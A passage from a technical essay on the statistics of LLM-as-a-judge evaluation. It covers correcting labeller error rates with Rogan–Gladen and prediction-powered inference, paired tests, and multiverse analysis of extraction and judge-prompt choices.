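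|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 7 points | 196 | 280 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 3.5 points | 683 | 976 |
| 0.90 and 0.87 | 2.1 points | 1,771 | 2,530 |

Even for the largest of these differences, people must read 280 of the 400 answers to each phrasing. Rare categories require more reading. If only 4% of answers are refusals, people must read about 4,900 randomly sampled answers to find 196 refusals.

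Many validation samples are far smaller, and a non-significant difference in a small sample doesn't show that the error rates are equal. With 50 true "yes" answers per phrasing, a test would miss the fall from 0.90 to 0.80 about 70% of the time. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* found no significant difference in false-positive rates (p = 0.105), although the observed rates ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%.

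A confidence interval is more informative. Suppose the labeller recognises 45 of 50 true "yes" answers to phrasing A and 44 of 50 to phrasing B. The difference is two points, but its 95% interval runs from about 10 points in B's favour to 14 in A's. With a 0.70 share of "yes" answers, the labeller could be creating a false gap of up to ten points (0.70 × 14). A researcher who wants to claim equal error rates should decide beforehand how large a difference would be harmless, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. If both sensitivities are 0.90, showing that they differ by less than five points takes about 620 true "yes" answers per phrasing.

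Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels between the two categories. It aims for the most precise estimate of the true share after correction, and it assumes that the error rates are low. Let p be the share of "yes" labels, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of human-labelled answers that mean "yes" and "not yes". Then

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

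People first label a small pilot, for example ten answers of each kind, to get rough error rates for the formula. For phrasing A, p is 0.645 and the ratio is 0.39, so 200 labels should cover 144 "yes" answers and 56 others. A random sample would contain about 140 and 60, so the rule makes little difference here. For refusals at 4%, with the same error rates, the rule gives 23 refusals among 200 answers, while a random sample would contain about eight.

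People have to read an answer to know its true category, so reaching those numbers means reading extra answers. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, don't count this extra reading and still find that an automatic judge often saves no human work. They had models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and tested model needed fewer human labels than having people grade a random sample. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using its judgments to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy would take four times as many human labels as direct grading.

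Recognising a "yes" is easier than grading an exam. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the labeller in the running example would halve the number of human labels needed for phrasing A, given an unlimited supply of automatically labelled answers. It would not reduce that number for phrasing B, where its sensitivity is 0.80. At ten seconds an answer, one person could read all 800 answers in under two and a half hours, and the labeller's error rates would no longer matter. A validation sample makes more sense for tests with many thousands of answers.

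### When a judge treats two conditions differently

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examines the use of a judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct a comparison with another model, and proposes two checks before trusting the result. Youden's J should be reasonably high for both models, because the correction divides by J and a small J magnifies any error. The difference in J between the models should also be close to zero, with a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a large difference.

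In Fiedler's simulations, two models truly differed in accuracy by five percentage points. When their J values differed by only 0.05, 95% confidence intervals based on shared error rates missed the true difference too often, even at moderate values of J. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates gave a result further from the truth than the uncorrected labels did. Using separate error rates for each model removed much of this bias, but the estimates became very imprecise when J was low.

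Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The shared correction used error rates measured only on Qwen's answers. The gaps in the table are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True gap | Uncorrected | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
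|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 |

In biology, Gemma was the more accurate model, but Qwen already scored higher on the uncorrected labels. The shared correction made this error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. With both judges, the confidence intervals for the uncorrected and shared-correction gaps excluded zero. The error came mostly from a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model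 avoided a statistically significant result in the wrong direction, but with J near zero for Gemma, the interval for Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler's checks would have caught the biology case, since the intervals for the difference in J were well away from zero. They would have missed the maths case, where the intervals included zero for both judges but the shared correction still gave a clearly negative gap between two models of almost equal accuracy.

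The difference in J is also unreliable on its own, because opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out. If sensitivity rises by five points from phrasing A to phrasing B and specificity falls by five, J is the same for both, yet the labels show a false gap of five points whatever the true share. Similarly, in engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, while its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the uncorrected gap was about eight points too large. It is safer to report both rates for each phrasing, with intervals, and J only as a summary.

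Fiedler compares two models, so the comparison applies to phrasings only by analogy. The algebra is the same, but one model's answers to two wordings of a question probably differ less in style than answers from two different companies' models, and differences as large as those in biology would be surprising. The prompts in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* are a closer parallel because the same models answered all of them, although those prompts differed in more than wording.

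### Reusing error rates

Human labels are expensive, so researchers will want to reuse error rates from an earlier test. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the share of "yes" answers has changed, as long as the labeller still treats answers with the same meaning the same way. They warn that differences in length, style or type of prompt can break this condition.

Fiedler's results suggest that a judge's error rates often change with a new model or topic. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers, its J was 0.40 in maths, 0.34 in engineering, 0.14 in law and 0.09 in biology. Error rates measured on the maths questions would have been badly wrong for law and biology.

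Lee and colleagues suggest that future work measure error rates separately for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones, to make the rates more portable. In the earlier example, the labeller recognised 95% of short yeses and 70% of long ones under both phrasings, and those two rates would carry over to a third phrasing with a different mix of lengths. This works only if length, or whatever else the researcher divides the answers by, accounts for most of the difference in errors, so they still need a small sample from each new phrasing.

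Changing the grader takes much less work than changing the answers, because the human labels remain valid. A new version of a grader, or a reworded grading prompt, makes the old error rates obsolete, but the researcher can measure new ones by running the new grader on the stored validation sample, with no further human labelling. This is a good reason to keep the full text of every human-labelled answer, and to repeat the check whenever the company behind a hosted grader updates it.

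## Correcting the estimate and the test

A researcher who has estimated a labeller's error rates can work backwards from the labels to the meanings. The expected share of "yes" labels is p = (1 − specificity) + J × π. Solving this for the true share π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It subtracts the false alarms that would occur if none of the answers meant "yes", then divides by J to undo the shrinkage.

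In the running example with unequal error rates, specificity is 0.95 for both phrasings, but sensitivity is 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B. The labelled shares of 0.645 and 0.575 become

- A: (0.645 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.70
- B: (0.575 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.70

The false gap disappears here because each phrasing is corrected with its own error rates. Using A's rates for both would give B a corrected share of 0.525/0.85, or about 0.62. The false gap would then grow from seven points to about eight, which is worse than making no correction. Fiedler's comparisons of two models went wrong in the same way.

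The earlier correction for agreement rates, (observed agreement − f) / (s − f), has the same form. It again needs separate values of s and f for pairs within a phrasing and pairs between phrasings. In the earlier example of a failed baseline, s was 0.95 within phrasings and 0.90 between them, and f was 0.05 for both. The corrected agreement rate is 0.58 in both cases, from (0.572 − 0.05) / 0.90 within phrasings and (0.543 − 0.05) / 0.85 between them.

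### Several categories

With more than two categories, p = πM, so multiplying by the inverse of the confusion matrix M recovers the true shares:

π = pM⁻¹

In the earlier example with "yes", "no" and "it depends", the labelled share of "it depends" was 0.34 under A and 0.28 under B. Inverting that confusion matrix gives

true "it depends" = 1.314 × labelled "it depends" − 0.466 × labelled "yes" − 0.047 × labelled "no"

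The formula removes the stray yeses and noes and scales up what remains. It gives the true share, 0.20, for both phrasings.

If the labeller treats two categories almost alike, the inverse is unstable or doesn't exist, because the labels contain little information about how to divide answers between them. Even a matrix that can be inverted reliably takes many human labels to estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers rated in six categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and used another 200 examples to estimate the matrix. The simulated judge avoided extreme ratings, so it gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" instead of the true 250. The correction brought this down to about 265 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8. For real data, they suggest merging rare categories or, if the categories are ordered, assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring ones.

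### The uncertainty of a corrected share

The corrected share depends on three estimates: the share of "yes" labels, the sensitivity and the specificity. Let n be the number of automatically labelled answers, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of human-labelled answers that mean "yes" and "not yes". If the human-labelled answers are separate from the other n, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + π² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ ] / J²

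The weights reflect how far each mistake moves the result. For example, overestimating sensitivity by 0.01 lowers the corrected share by 0.01 × π/J.

Suppose that people label 100 additional answers to each phrasing, and that 70 of each 100 mean "yes". The standard error of the corrected share is then 0.043 for A and 0.058 for B, and the standard error of the difference is 0.072. Comparing the two sets of human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.065, so using the 800 automatic labels makes the comparison less precise. About 60% of B's variance comes from uncertainty about the labeller's sensitivity for that phrasing, which more automatic labels can't reduce. Even with unlimited automatic labels, the standard error of the difference would be 0.058.

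The formula understates the uncertainty if the labeller happens to make no mistakes in the validation sample, because it treats the error rates as known to be zero. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each of the two validation counts, so 70 correct labels out of 70 become 71 out of 72. They make a similar adjustment to the share of "yes" labels. In simulations with 1,000 automatic and 200 human labels, their 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time. Intervals based on uncorrected labels almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true share.

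Tests with many questions need a different method, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. A bootstrap can allow for this by resampling whole questions:

1. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Keep all the answers to each question together, under both phrasings.
2. Resample the questions in the validation sample in the same way, and recalculate the error rates for each phrasing.
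3. Correct both shares and record the difference.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

If the validation answers come from the same questions as the test, a single draw of questions should serve for steps 1 and 2.

### A published correction of pair verdicts

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses a similar bootstrap. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments on 82 scientific papers. Its sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) were estimated from the 164 human-labelled pairs described earlier. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study resampled the papers, drew new error rates from binomial distributions based on those pairs, and corrected the result. It set negative estimates to zero.

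| Comments by | Judged similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0 to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3 to 9.0% |
| Two AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2 to 25.4% |

Before the correction, AI reviewers repeat each other about 3.5 times as often as human reviewers do, and after it, about six times as often. This increase depends on the false merge rate of 3.2%, which is uncertain and may not apply to pairs of human comments.

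The false merge rate from the calibration pairs may be too high for human reviewers. In 27 of the 94 dissimilar calibration pairs (29%), the two comments criticised the same part of a paper for different reasons. A judge is probably more likely to merge these than comments on different parts, but only about 9% of dissimilar pairs from different human reviewers are of this kind. If all three false merges occurred among those 27 pairs, the false merge rate for human reviewers would be about 1%. Their corrected overlap would then be 5.8%, and the ratio of AI to human overlap would fall back to about 3.6. AI reviewers would still overlap much more than human reviewers, but the published intervals understate the uncertainty in the factor of six.

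### When the correction doesn't change the test

If the error rates are equal for both phrasings, the correction divides the gap and its standard error by the same J, so z does not change. Suppose the true shares are 0.70 and 0.60, with 400 answers to each phrasing. The expected gap between the labelled shares is then 0.085 with a standard error of 0.034, so z is 2.47. The correction raises the gap to 0.10 and the standard error to 0.041, and z is still 2.47.

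Estimating J from 200 human labels, pooled across the phrasings, lowers z only to 2.45. If the labelled gap is zero, uncertainty about J has no effect, because zero divided by any J is zero. With equal error rates, a researcher therefore needs the correction only to report the size of an inconsistency.

If the researcher drops the assumption of equal error rates and estimates separate rates from 100 human labels per phrasing, z falls to 1.64 and the chance of detecting the ten-point gap falls from 69% to 37%.

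### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same human labels. It starts with the share of "yes" among them and uses the labeller to adjust for the luck of the draw. PPI++, a later version, works like this for each phrasing:

1. Calculate the share of "yes" among the human labels.
2. Calculate the labeller's share of "yes" on those same answers.
3. Calculate the labeller's share of "yes" on the remaining answers.
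4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, multiply by a weight λ, and add this to the result of step 1.

Suppose 66 of the 100 human-labelled answers to B mean "yes", four fewer than expected. The labeller marks 54% of these answers "yes", compared with 57.5% of the other 400, which suggests that the human-labelled sample contains too few yeses. With λ = 0.52, the corrected estimate is 0.66 + 0.52 × (0.575 − 0.54), or 0.678, which is closer to the true 0.70.

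The best weight depends on how informative the labels are. For B, 97% of the answers labelled "yes" really mean "yes", as do 33% of those labelled "not yes". The difference is 0.64, and multiplying it by the fraction of answers without human labels (400/500) gives a weight of 0.52. An uninformative labeller gets a weight of zero, so the estimate uses only the human labels. The original PPI always uses a weight of one.

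PPI++ needs no model of the labeller's errors. If people label a random sample of the answers to a phrasing, the labeller's expected share of "yes" is the same in that sample as in the remaining answers, however inaccurate the labeller is. The adjustment therefore averages zero and doesn't bias the estimate, unless the researcher chooses λ using the same human labels, which adds a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

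This reasoning fails if the human labels come from another phrasing. With A's human labels, the original PPI would estimate B's share as 0.70 + (0.575 − 0.645) = 0.63, leaving the whole false gap. Using A's labels can give the wrong estimate even when the error rates are equal. If B's true share were 0.60 and the labeller's error rates were the same as for A, the PPI estimate would be 0.615, while Rogan–Gladen with A's rates would give the correct 0.60. As Lee and colleagues show, PPI requires the labeller's average error to be the same in both data sets, and that average usually changes with the true share.

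### Comparing the two methods

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the labeller is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight has an even smaller variance, the smallest possible for yes/no labels. The proof assumes that people label a random sample of the answers.

Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate error rates. It doesn't use the share of those labels that are "yes", which is itself an estimate of π. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that PPI++ is exactly as precise as the best weighted average of the Rogan–Gladen estimate and the human-only estimate.

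The next table compares the methods using 400 automatic and 100 human labels per phrasing. In the two middle columns, the true shares are equal, but the labeller's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80. In the last column, the error rates are equal, and the true shares are 0.70 and 0.60.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
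| Uncorrected labels | 0.034 | 53% | 69% |
| Rogan–Gladen, A's error rates for both | 0.041 | 52% | 68% |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 0.072 | 5% | 37% |
| Human labels alone | 0.065 | 5% | 32% |
| PPI | 0.058 | 5% | 47% |
| PPI++ | 0.048 | 5% | 60% |

PPI++ protects against unequal error rates with a modest loss of power, so it seems the best default when people can label a random sample of answers to each phrasing. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the human labels come from an earlier test and there is good reason to think the error rates still apply.

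Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. They corrected the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 using human labels for 10% of each data set, or 41 to 49 labels. The average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. This was a hard test for Rogan–Gladen, because the judges' J values were only 0.14 to 0.46. The judges' verdicts don't seem to have narrowed the PPI++ intervals, since a standard interval from the human labels alone would be about 0.25 wide.

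### Testing a flip rate against a limit

Sometimes a researcher wants to know whether a model's flip rate is below an acceptable limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for failure rates in general. The test converts the limit into the rate the judge would report, then lowers that threshold to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge.

Let α be the limit, d the probability that the judge detects a real flip, and e the probability that it reports a false one. At the limit, the judge would on average report a rate of

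α′ = e + (d − e)α

For a test at the 5% level, the reported rate must be below

α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α²d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − α)²e(1 − e)/m₀ ]

where n is the number of pairs that only the judge has labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled pairs with and without a real flip.

Suppose that the limit on the true flip rate is 10%, and that the judge detects 90% of real flips and reports a false flip for 5% of the other pairs. At the limit, it would report flips in 13.5% of pairs. With 10,000 judged pairs and error rates known exactly, the threshold for passing would be 12.9%. If the error rates are instead estimated from 400 human-labelled pairs, 40 of them real flips, the threshold falls to 11.5%. A model with a true flip rate of about 7.7% would then have an even chance of passing.

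Feng and colleagues also derive when this test has more power than a test using only the human labels. If R is the true flip rate and both samples are large, the condition is

(d − e)² > [ α²d(1 − d)/R + (1 − α)²e(1 − e)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

When real flips are rare, the judge's rate of false flips matters most. For a true flip rate of 5%, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 1.23, so the human labels alone do better. If the judge's rate of false flips were 1% instead of 5%, the two sides would be 0.79 and 0.56, and the judge would be worth using.

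Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about estimating a share. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are equal and automatic labels are unlimited. Their condition then implies that, at a true share of 0.70, Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone only if both rates are at least 0.87. If the true share is 0.04, as with refusals, both must be at least about 0.97. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

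The guarantee in *Noisy but Valid* is approximate because it relies on normal approximations, which are inaccurate when validation samples are very small or events are rare. In the paper's experiments, tests based on PPI usually had more power than its own test. Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because explicit error rates show what is wrong with a judge and help in choosing a better one.

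Comparing two phrasings requires the same allowance for uncertainty, so the corrected gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. In the running example, this threshold is about 14 percentage points with Rogan–Gladen and 9 with PPI++.

### Paired answers

Many consistency tests ask each question in two phrasings, A and B, and collect one answer to each phrasing. McNemar's test suits this design. It compares the number of questions that get a "yes" only under A with the number that get a "yes" only under B, and leaves out the rest. In 2005, Lyles and colleagues extended the test to handle misclassified answers.

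Pairing can make a false gap look more convincing. Suppose the true answers to 1,000 questions are 70% "yes" under both phrasings, with 50 questions changing in each direction. If sensitivity falls from 0.90 under A to 0.80 under B and the labelling errors are independent, about 172 questions will be labelled "yes" only under A and 102 only under B. McNemar's z is 4.2, compared with 3.2 for an unpaired test on the same number of answers.

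Correcting each phrasing's share separately still removes the gap, even if the labeller's errors on the two answers are related. Correcting the flip rate is harder. Let Π be the two-by-two table of true answer pairs, P the table of labelled pairs, and M_A and M_B the confusion matrices. If the errors are independent given the meanings, then

P = M_AᵀΠM_B

and inverting both matrices recovers Π. But with deterministic decoding, a model often gives identical answers to both phrasings, and a parser then makes the same mistake twice. Suppose that sensitivity is 0.90 for both phrasings, and that this happens on every question whose meaning doesn't change. The observed flip rate would be 8.6%, quite close to the true 10%. The correction would subtract false flips that never occurred and give an impossible result of about −9%.

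PPI++ avoids this assumption. Each question scores +1 if only the answer to A is "yes", −1 if only the answer to B is, and 0 otherwise. People score a random sample of questions, the labeller scores all of them, and the four steps above estimate the average difference. Scoring each question as "changed" or "unchanged" instead gives the flip rate. In both cases, people must label both answers to each question they check.

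### Limiting the possible error rates

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true share and both error rates together. They choose the values that make the human and automatic labels most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). Without restrictions, this estimate is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. They also require each error rate to stay within a 75% credible interval based on the human labels. For example, if the automatic labeller recognises 56 of 70 true yeses, its sensitivity must be between about 0.74 and 0.85.

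These limits prevent a small sample from producing extreme estimates. On data sets of toxic comments and unsafe responses, they lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the effect of 10% more data. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and calculating separate error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few human labels.

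Wrong limits cause a bias that more data won't remove. In the running example, fixing B's sensitivity at A's value of 0.90 would make the estimate for B about six points too low, even if both samples were a hundred times larger. The limits should come from human labels for the same phrasing. So far the method handles only two categories, and the theory covers fixed error rates, not limits calculated from the same human labels.

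### When corrections break down

Fiedler's biology results showed how unstable a correction becomes when J is small. Lee and colleagues' analysis suggests that when sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the correction needs about 110 human labels, split evenly between the two categories, before its average error is smaller than that of the uncorrected labels. Even then, its variance may be enormous. PPI++ works better with a weak labeller because the weight it gives to that labeller's output shrinks towards zero.

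The Rogan–Gladen estimate can also be negative, if the share of "yes" labels is below the labeller's false alarm rate, or above one, if that share exceeds the sensitivity. If a labeller flags 4% of answers as refusals and its estimated false alarm rate is 5%, the corrected refusal rate is −1.2%.

Reporting a negative estimate as zero is reasonable for a single rate, but the researcher should subtract the two phrasings' estimates before removing negative values. Otherwise, estimates of −3% and −1% would both become zero, hiding the difference between them. An estimate far outside the possible range also suggests that the error rates don't fit the data. If the labeller had a 5% false alarm rate in the validation sample but flags only 2% of 2,000 new answers, chance can't explain the gap, so its false alarm rate on the new answers must be lower.

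An observed rate of zero can be especially misleading. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report that the automatic quality check on their company's food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A model judge had detected many such problems, but the check responded only to technical failures and a few fixed rules. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the missed defects, because its estimate is zero or negative when nothing is flagged.

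If a labeller's sensitivity is known, a result of zero refusals puts an upper limit on the true refusal rate. When a labeller finds no refusals in 400 answers, the rate at which it flags answers is below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. The true refusal rate is then below about 0.8% if the labeller catches 90% of refusals, but could be as high as 7.5% if it catches only 10%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero can't limit the true rate without independent human data, which is right when the sensitivity is unknown.

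## Repeating the test under other extraction rules

Every correction in the previous section needs human labels. A researcher with few or none can still rerun the test with other reasonable rules for turning answers into labels and check whether the result changes.

Psychologists developed this approach for choices in data processing. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, named it multiverse analysis and tried it on a published study of 275 women. The study had reported that the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original researchers had to make choices such as which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile and whether to count a woman who was dating one partner as single. Steegen et al. listed reasonable options for each choice, which gave 180 combinations, and dropped 60 in which the choices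 contradicted each other. Only 7 of the remaining 120 produced a significant result.

### Choosing the rules before seeing the results

A researcher with many rules to choose from can often find one that gives the result they want. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, showed this for the choice of model and prompt. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing, with five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, using the models' labels and human labels separately. In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt did. Using only the seven best models lowered this to 69.7%.

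The researcher therefore has to write down the rules first and report the results of all of them. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* points out that researchers can still add or omit rules selectively in a multiverse analysis, and proposes asking other people to suggest the options.

A rule belongs on the list if the researcher would have been willing to report it as the only analysis. Steegen et al. took their options from the original team's other papers where they could, and someone testing consistency can borrow parsers and grading prompts from published tests. *Specification Curve* (2015), a working paper by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, also requires the options to be statistically valid and not redundant. Including ten grading prompts that differ only in punctuation, for example, would count the same choice ten times.

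For the touch-typing question, the list might look like this:

| Choice | Options | Labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Search rule | "Final answer:" line only; any "yes" or "no" | Parser |
| Unparsed answers | drop; count as "not yes"; keep as a category | Parser |
| Entailment threshold | 0.5; 0.7; 0.9 | Entailment model |
| Clustering rule | greedy; every pair must match | Entailment model |
| Judge model | two, from different companies | Grader |
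| Judge prompt | three wordings | Grader |
| Categories | "yes" and "not yes"; "yes", "no", "it depends" and refusal | Grader |

Crossing all seven choices would give 432 combinations, but most make no sense because a parser has no entailment threshold and a grader does not use a clustering rule. Crossing only the choices that apply to each labeller gives 6 parser rules, 6 entailment rules and 12 grader rules, or 24 in total.

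Changing the number of categories changes the question being tested, so a disagreement between the results for two categories and for four doesn't show whether there are labelling errors. The two sets of results belong in separate tables or panels.

### Showing all the results together

Steegen et al. displayed their results as histograms of p-values. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, sorted the estimated effects by size and plotted them as a curve. Marks under each point show which options produced it, so a reader can see which choices matter most. Effect sizes are more informative than p-values alone for a consistency test, because dropping unparsed answers shrinks the sample, which can by itself raise the p-value.

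The next table shows the results that seven of the rules might give in the running example, with 400 answers to each phrasing. The error rates are invented, except the first grader's, which are the ones used so far. Each rule recognises a smaller share of the "yes" answers to B than to A, but has the same false alarm rate for both phrasings. That rate is between 0 and 10%, depending on the rule.

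| Rule | "Yes" answers recognised, A and B | Labelled share, A | Labelled share, B | Gap in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict parser, unparsed dropped | 80%, 65% | 0.651 | 0.603 | −4.9 | 0.20 |
| Grader, second prompt | 94%, 87% | 0.679 | 0.630 | −4.9 | 0.14 |
| Loose parser | 92%, 84% | 0.674 | 0.618 | −5.6 | 0.10 |
| Grader, first prompt | 90%, 80% | 0.645 | 0.575 | −7.0 | 0.04 |
| Entailment, threshold 0.5 | 88%, 76% | 0.631 | 0.547 | −8.4 | 0.02 |
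| Strict parser, unparsed count as "not yes" | 80%, 65% | 0.560 | 0.455 | −10.5 | 0.003 |
| Entailment, threshold 0.9 | 78%, 62% | 0.552 | 0.440 | −11.2 | 0.001 |

The spread shows how much the estimate depends on the rule. Here, changing only the treatment of unparsed answers more than doubles the gap, from 4.9 to 10.5 points, so the researcher should read those answers first.

### Why a majority of significant results proves nothing

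Four of the seven results are significant and all seven gaps have the same sign, but the model is consistent by construction. The true gap of zero lies outside the range of estimates, so the range isn't a confidence interval. All seven rules share a weakness, which is that they miss more of B's longer yeses. Any additional rule with that weakness would seem to support the false conclusion that the model is inconsistent.

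Removing the weakest extraction rules doesn't necessarily help. Baumann and colleagues excluded any combination of model and prompt that failed to give a usable label in more than 1% of cases. That standard would remove both strict-parser results, but three of the remaining five would still be significant.

All seven rules are also applied to the same 800 answers. If the two batches of answers differ by chance, most good rules will detect that same difference, so the seven results are far from independent.

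Simonsohn and colleagues deal with this second problem through a joint test of all the specifications. In a consistency test, a researcher can build one by randomly reassigning the pooled answers to the two phrasings, recalculating the gap under every rule, recording the median gap, and repeating this thousands of times. If the labellers don't see the phrasing, their labels stay the same after each reassignment. But this still tests strings, so an error that all the rules share can make the joint p-value small even for a consistent model.

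Baumann and colleagues' data show that agreement between models offers little protection against false positives when someone can search for that agreement. For 61.1% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least two of the seven best models gave a false positive with the same prompt. Using different models doesn't prevent this, because models trained on similar text make some of the same mistakes.

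Agreement between judges can also hide their errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared 60 combinations of judge model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to difficult questions. It used the majority verdict as the reference label for the 553 answers on which at least 90% of the combinations agreed. Average accuracy against these labels was 96.5%, but a mistake that nearly all the judges made would count as correct.

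Results that disagree are also hard to interpret. A labeller with a low J makes real differences look smaller, so a non-significant result from a poor parser is weak evidence against a significant one from a good grader. The researcher has to find out why the results differ, and counting how many are significant doesn't help with that.

### How much the judge's settings matter in practice

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 prompts. All the prompts defined harm the same way, but half asked the judge to assess each claim in a response separately and half asked for one overall verdict. Depending on the prompt, the judge marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or the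 judge's role shifted the share marked harmful by up to 20.1 percentage points.

The models' rates moved by different amounts, so comparisons between models changed too. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, while the gap between it and DeepSeek V3 ranged from 10 to 32 points. All six claim-by-claim prompts gave GLM-5 a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 2 to 7 points, but the six overall prompts put the two models within 2 points of each other, sometimes in the opposite order. Comparisons between two phrasings of a question can change in the same way, though probably by less.

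Most of the instability came from requests involving copyright, where the share of responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points across the judge prompts. In every other category, it varied by at most 5.4 points. Whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text counts as harmful is debatable, so a better judge might not remove the disagreement. Without human labels, Zhang can't determine which judge prompt is most accurate.

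Judges also change their verdicts when nothing about the set-up changes, and a multiverse analysis should separate this noise from the effect of the rule. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, did so with Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge decides which of two models answered a prompt better. The answers to 500 coding and maths prompts stayed fixed. GPT-4.1 judged them under eight set-ups that combined two sets of criteria, two output formats and the presence or absence of a task description. Yorke ran every set-up at least twice, at temperature 0. Some of the results were:

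| Change from the default set-up | Change in overall score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | about 1 point | 21.2% | – |
| Task description added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

More than a quarter of the outcomes changed in the test of the accuracy criteria, but the reruns show that most of those would have changed anyway. The last set-up also dropped several other instructions, so its effect isn't due to the missing reasoning alone. This set-up mainly turned wins and losses into ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes.

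Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, which makes close calls common, and each outcome combined two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. A grader labelling plain yeses and noes should change its labels much less often when rerun. But in consistency tests too, random changes mostly cancel out when "yes" shares are compared and add up in a flip rate, so anyone reporting a flip rate should rerun each grader unchanged as well as try other graders.

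Repeatability is also a poor guide to which set-up is right. When Yorke reran the set-up without reasoning, only 5.6% of its outcomes changed, but they differed from the default's far more than the outcomes of the other two set-ups did. Yorke has no human labels either, apart from four prompts with checkable answers.

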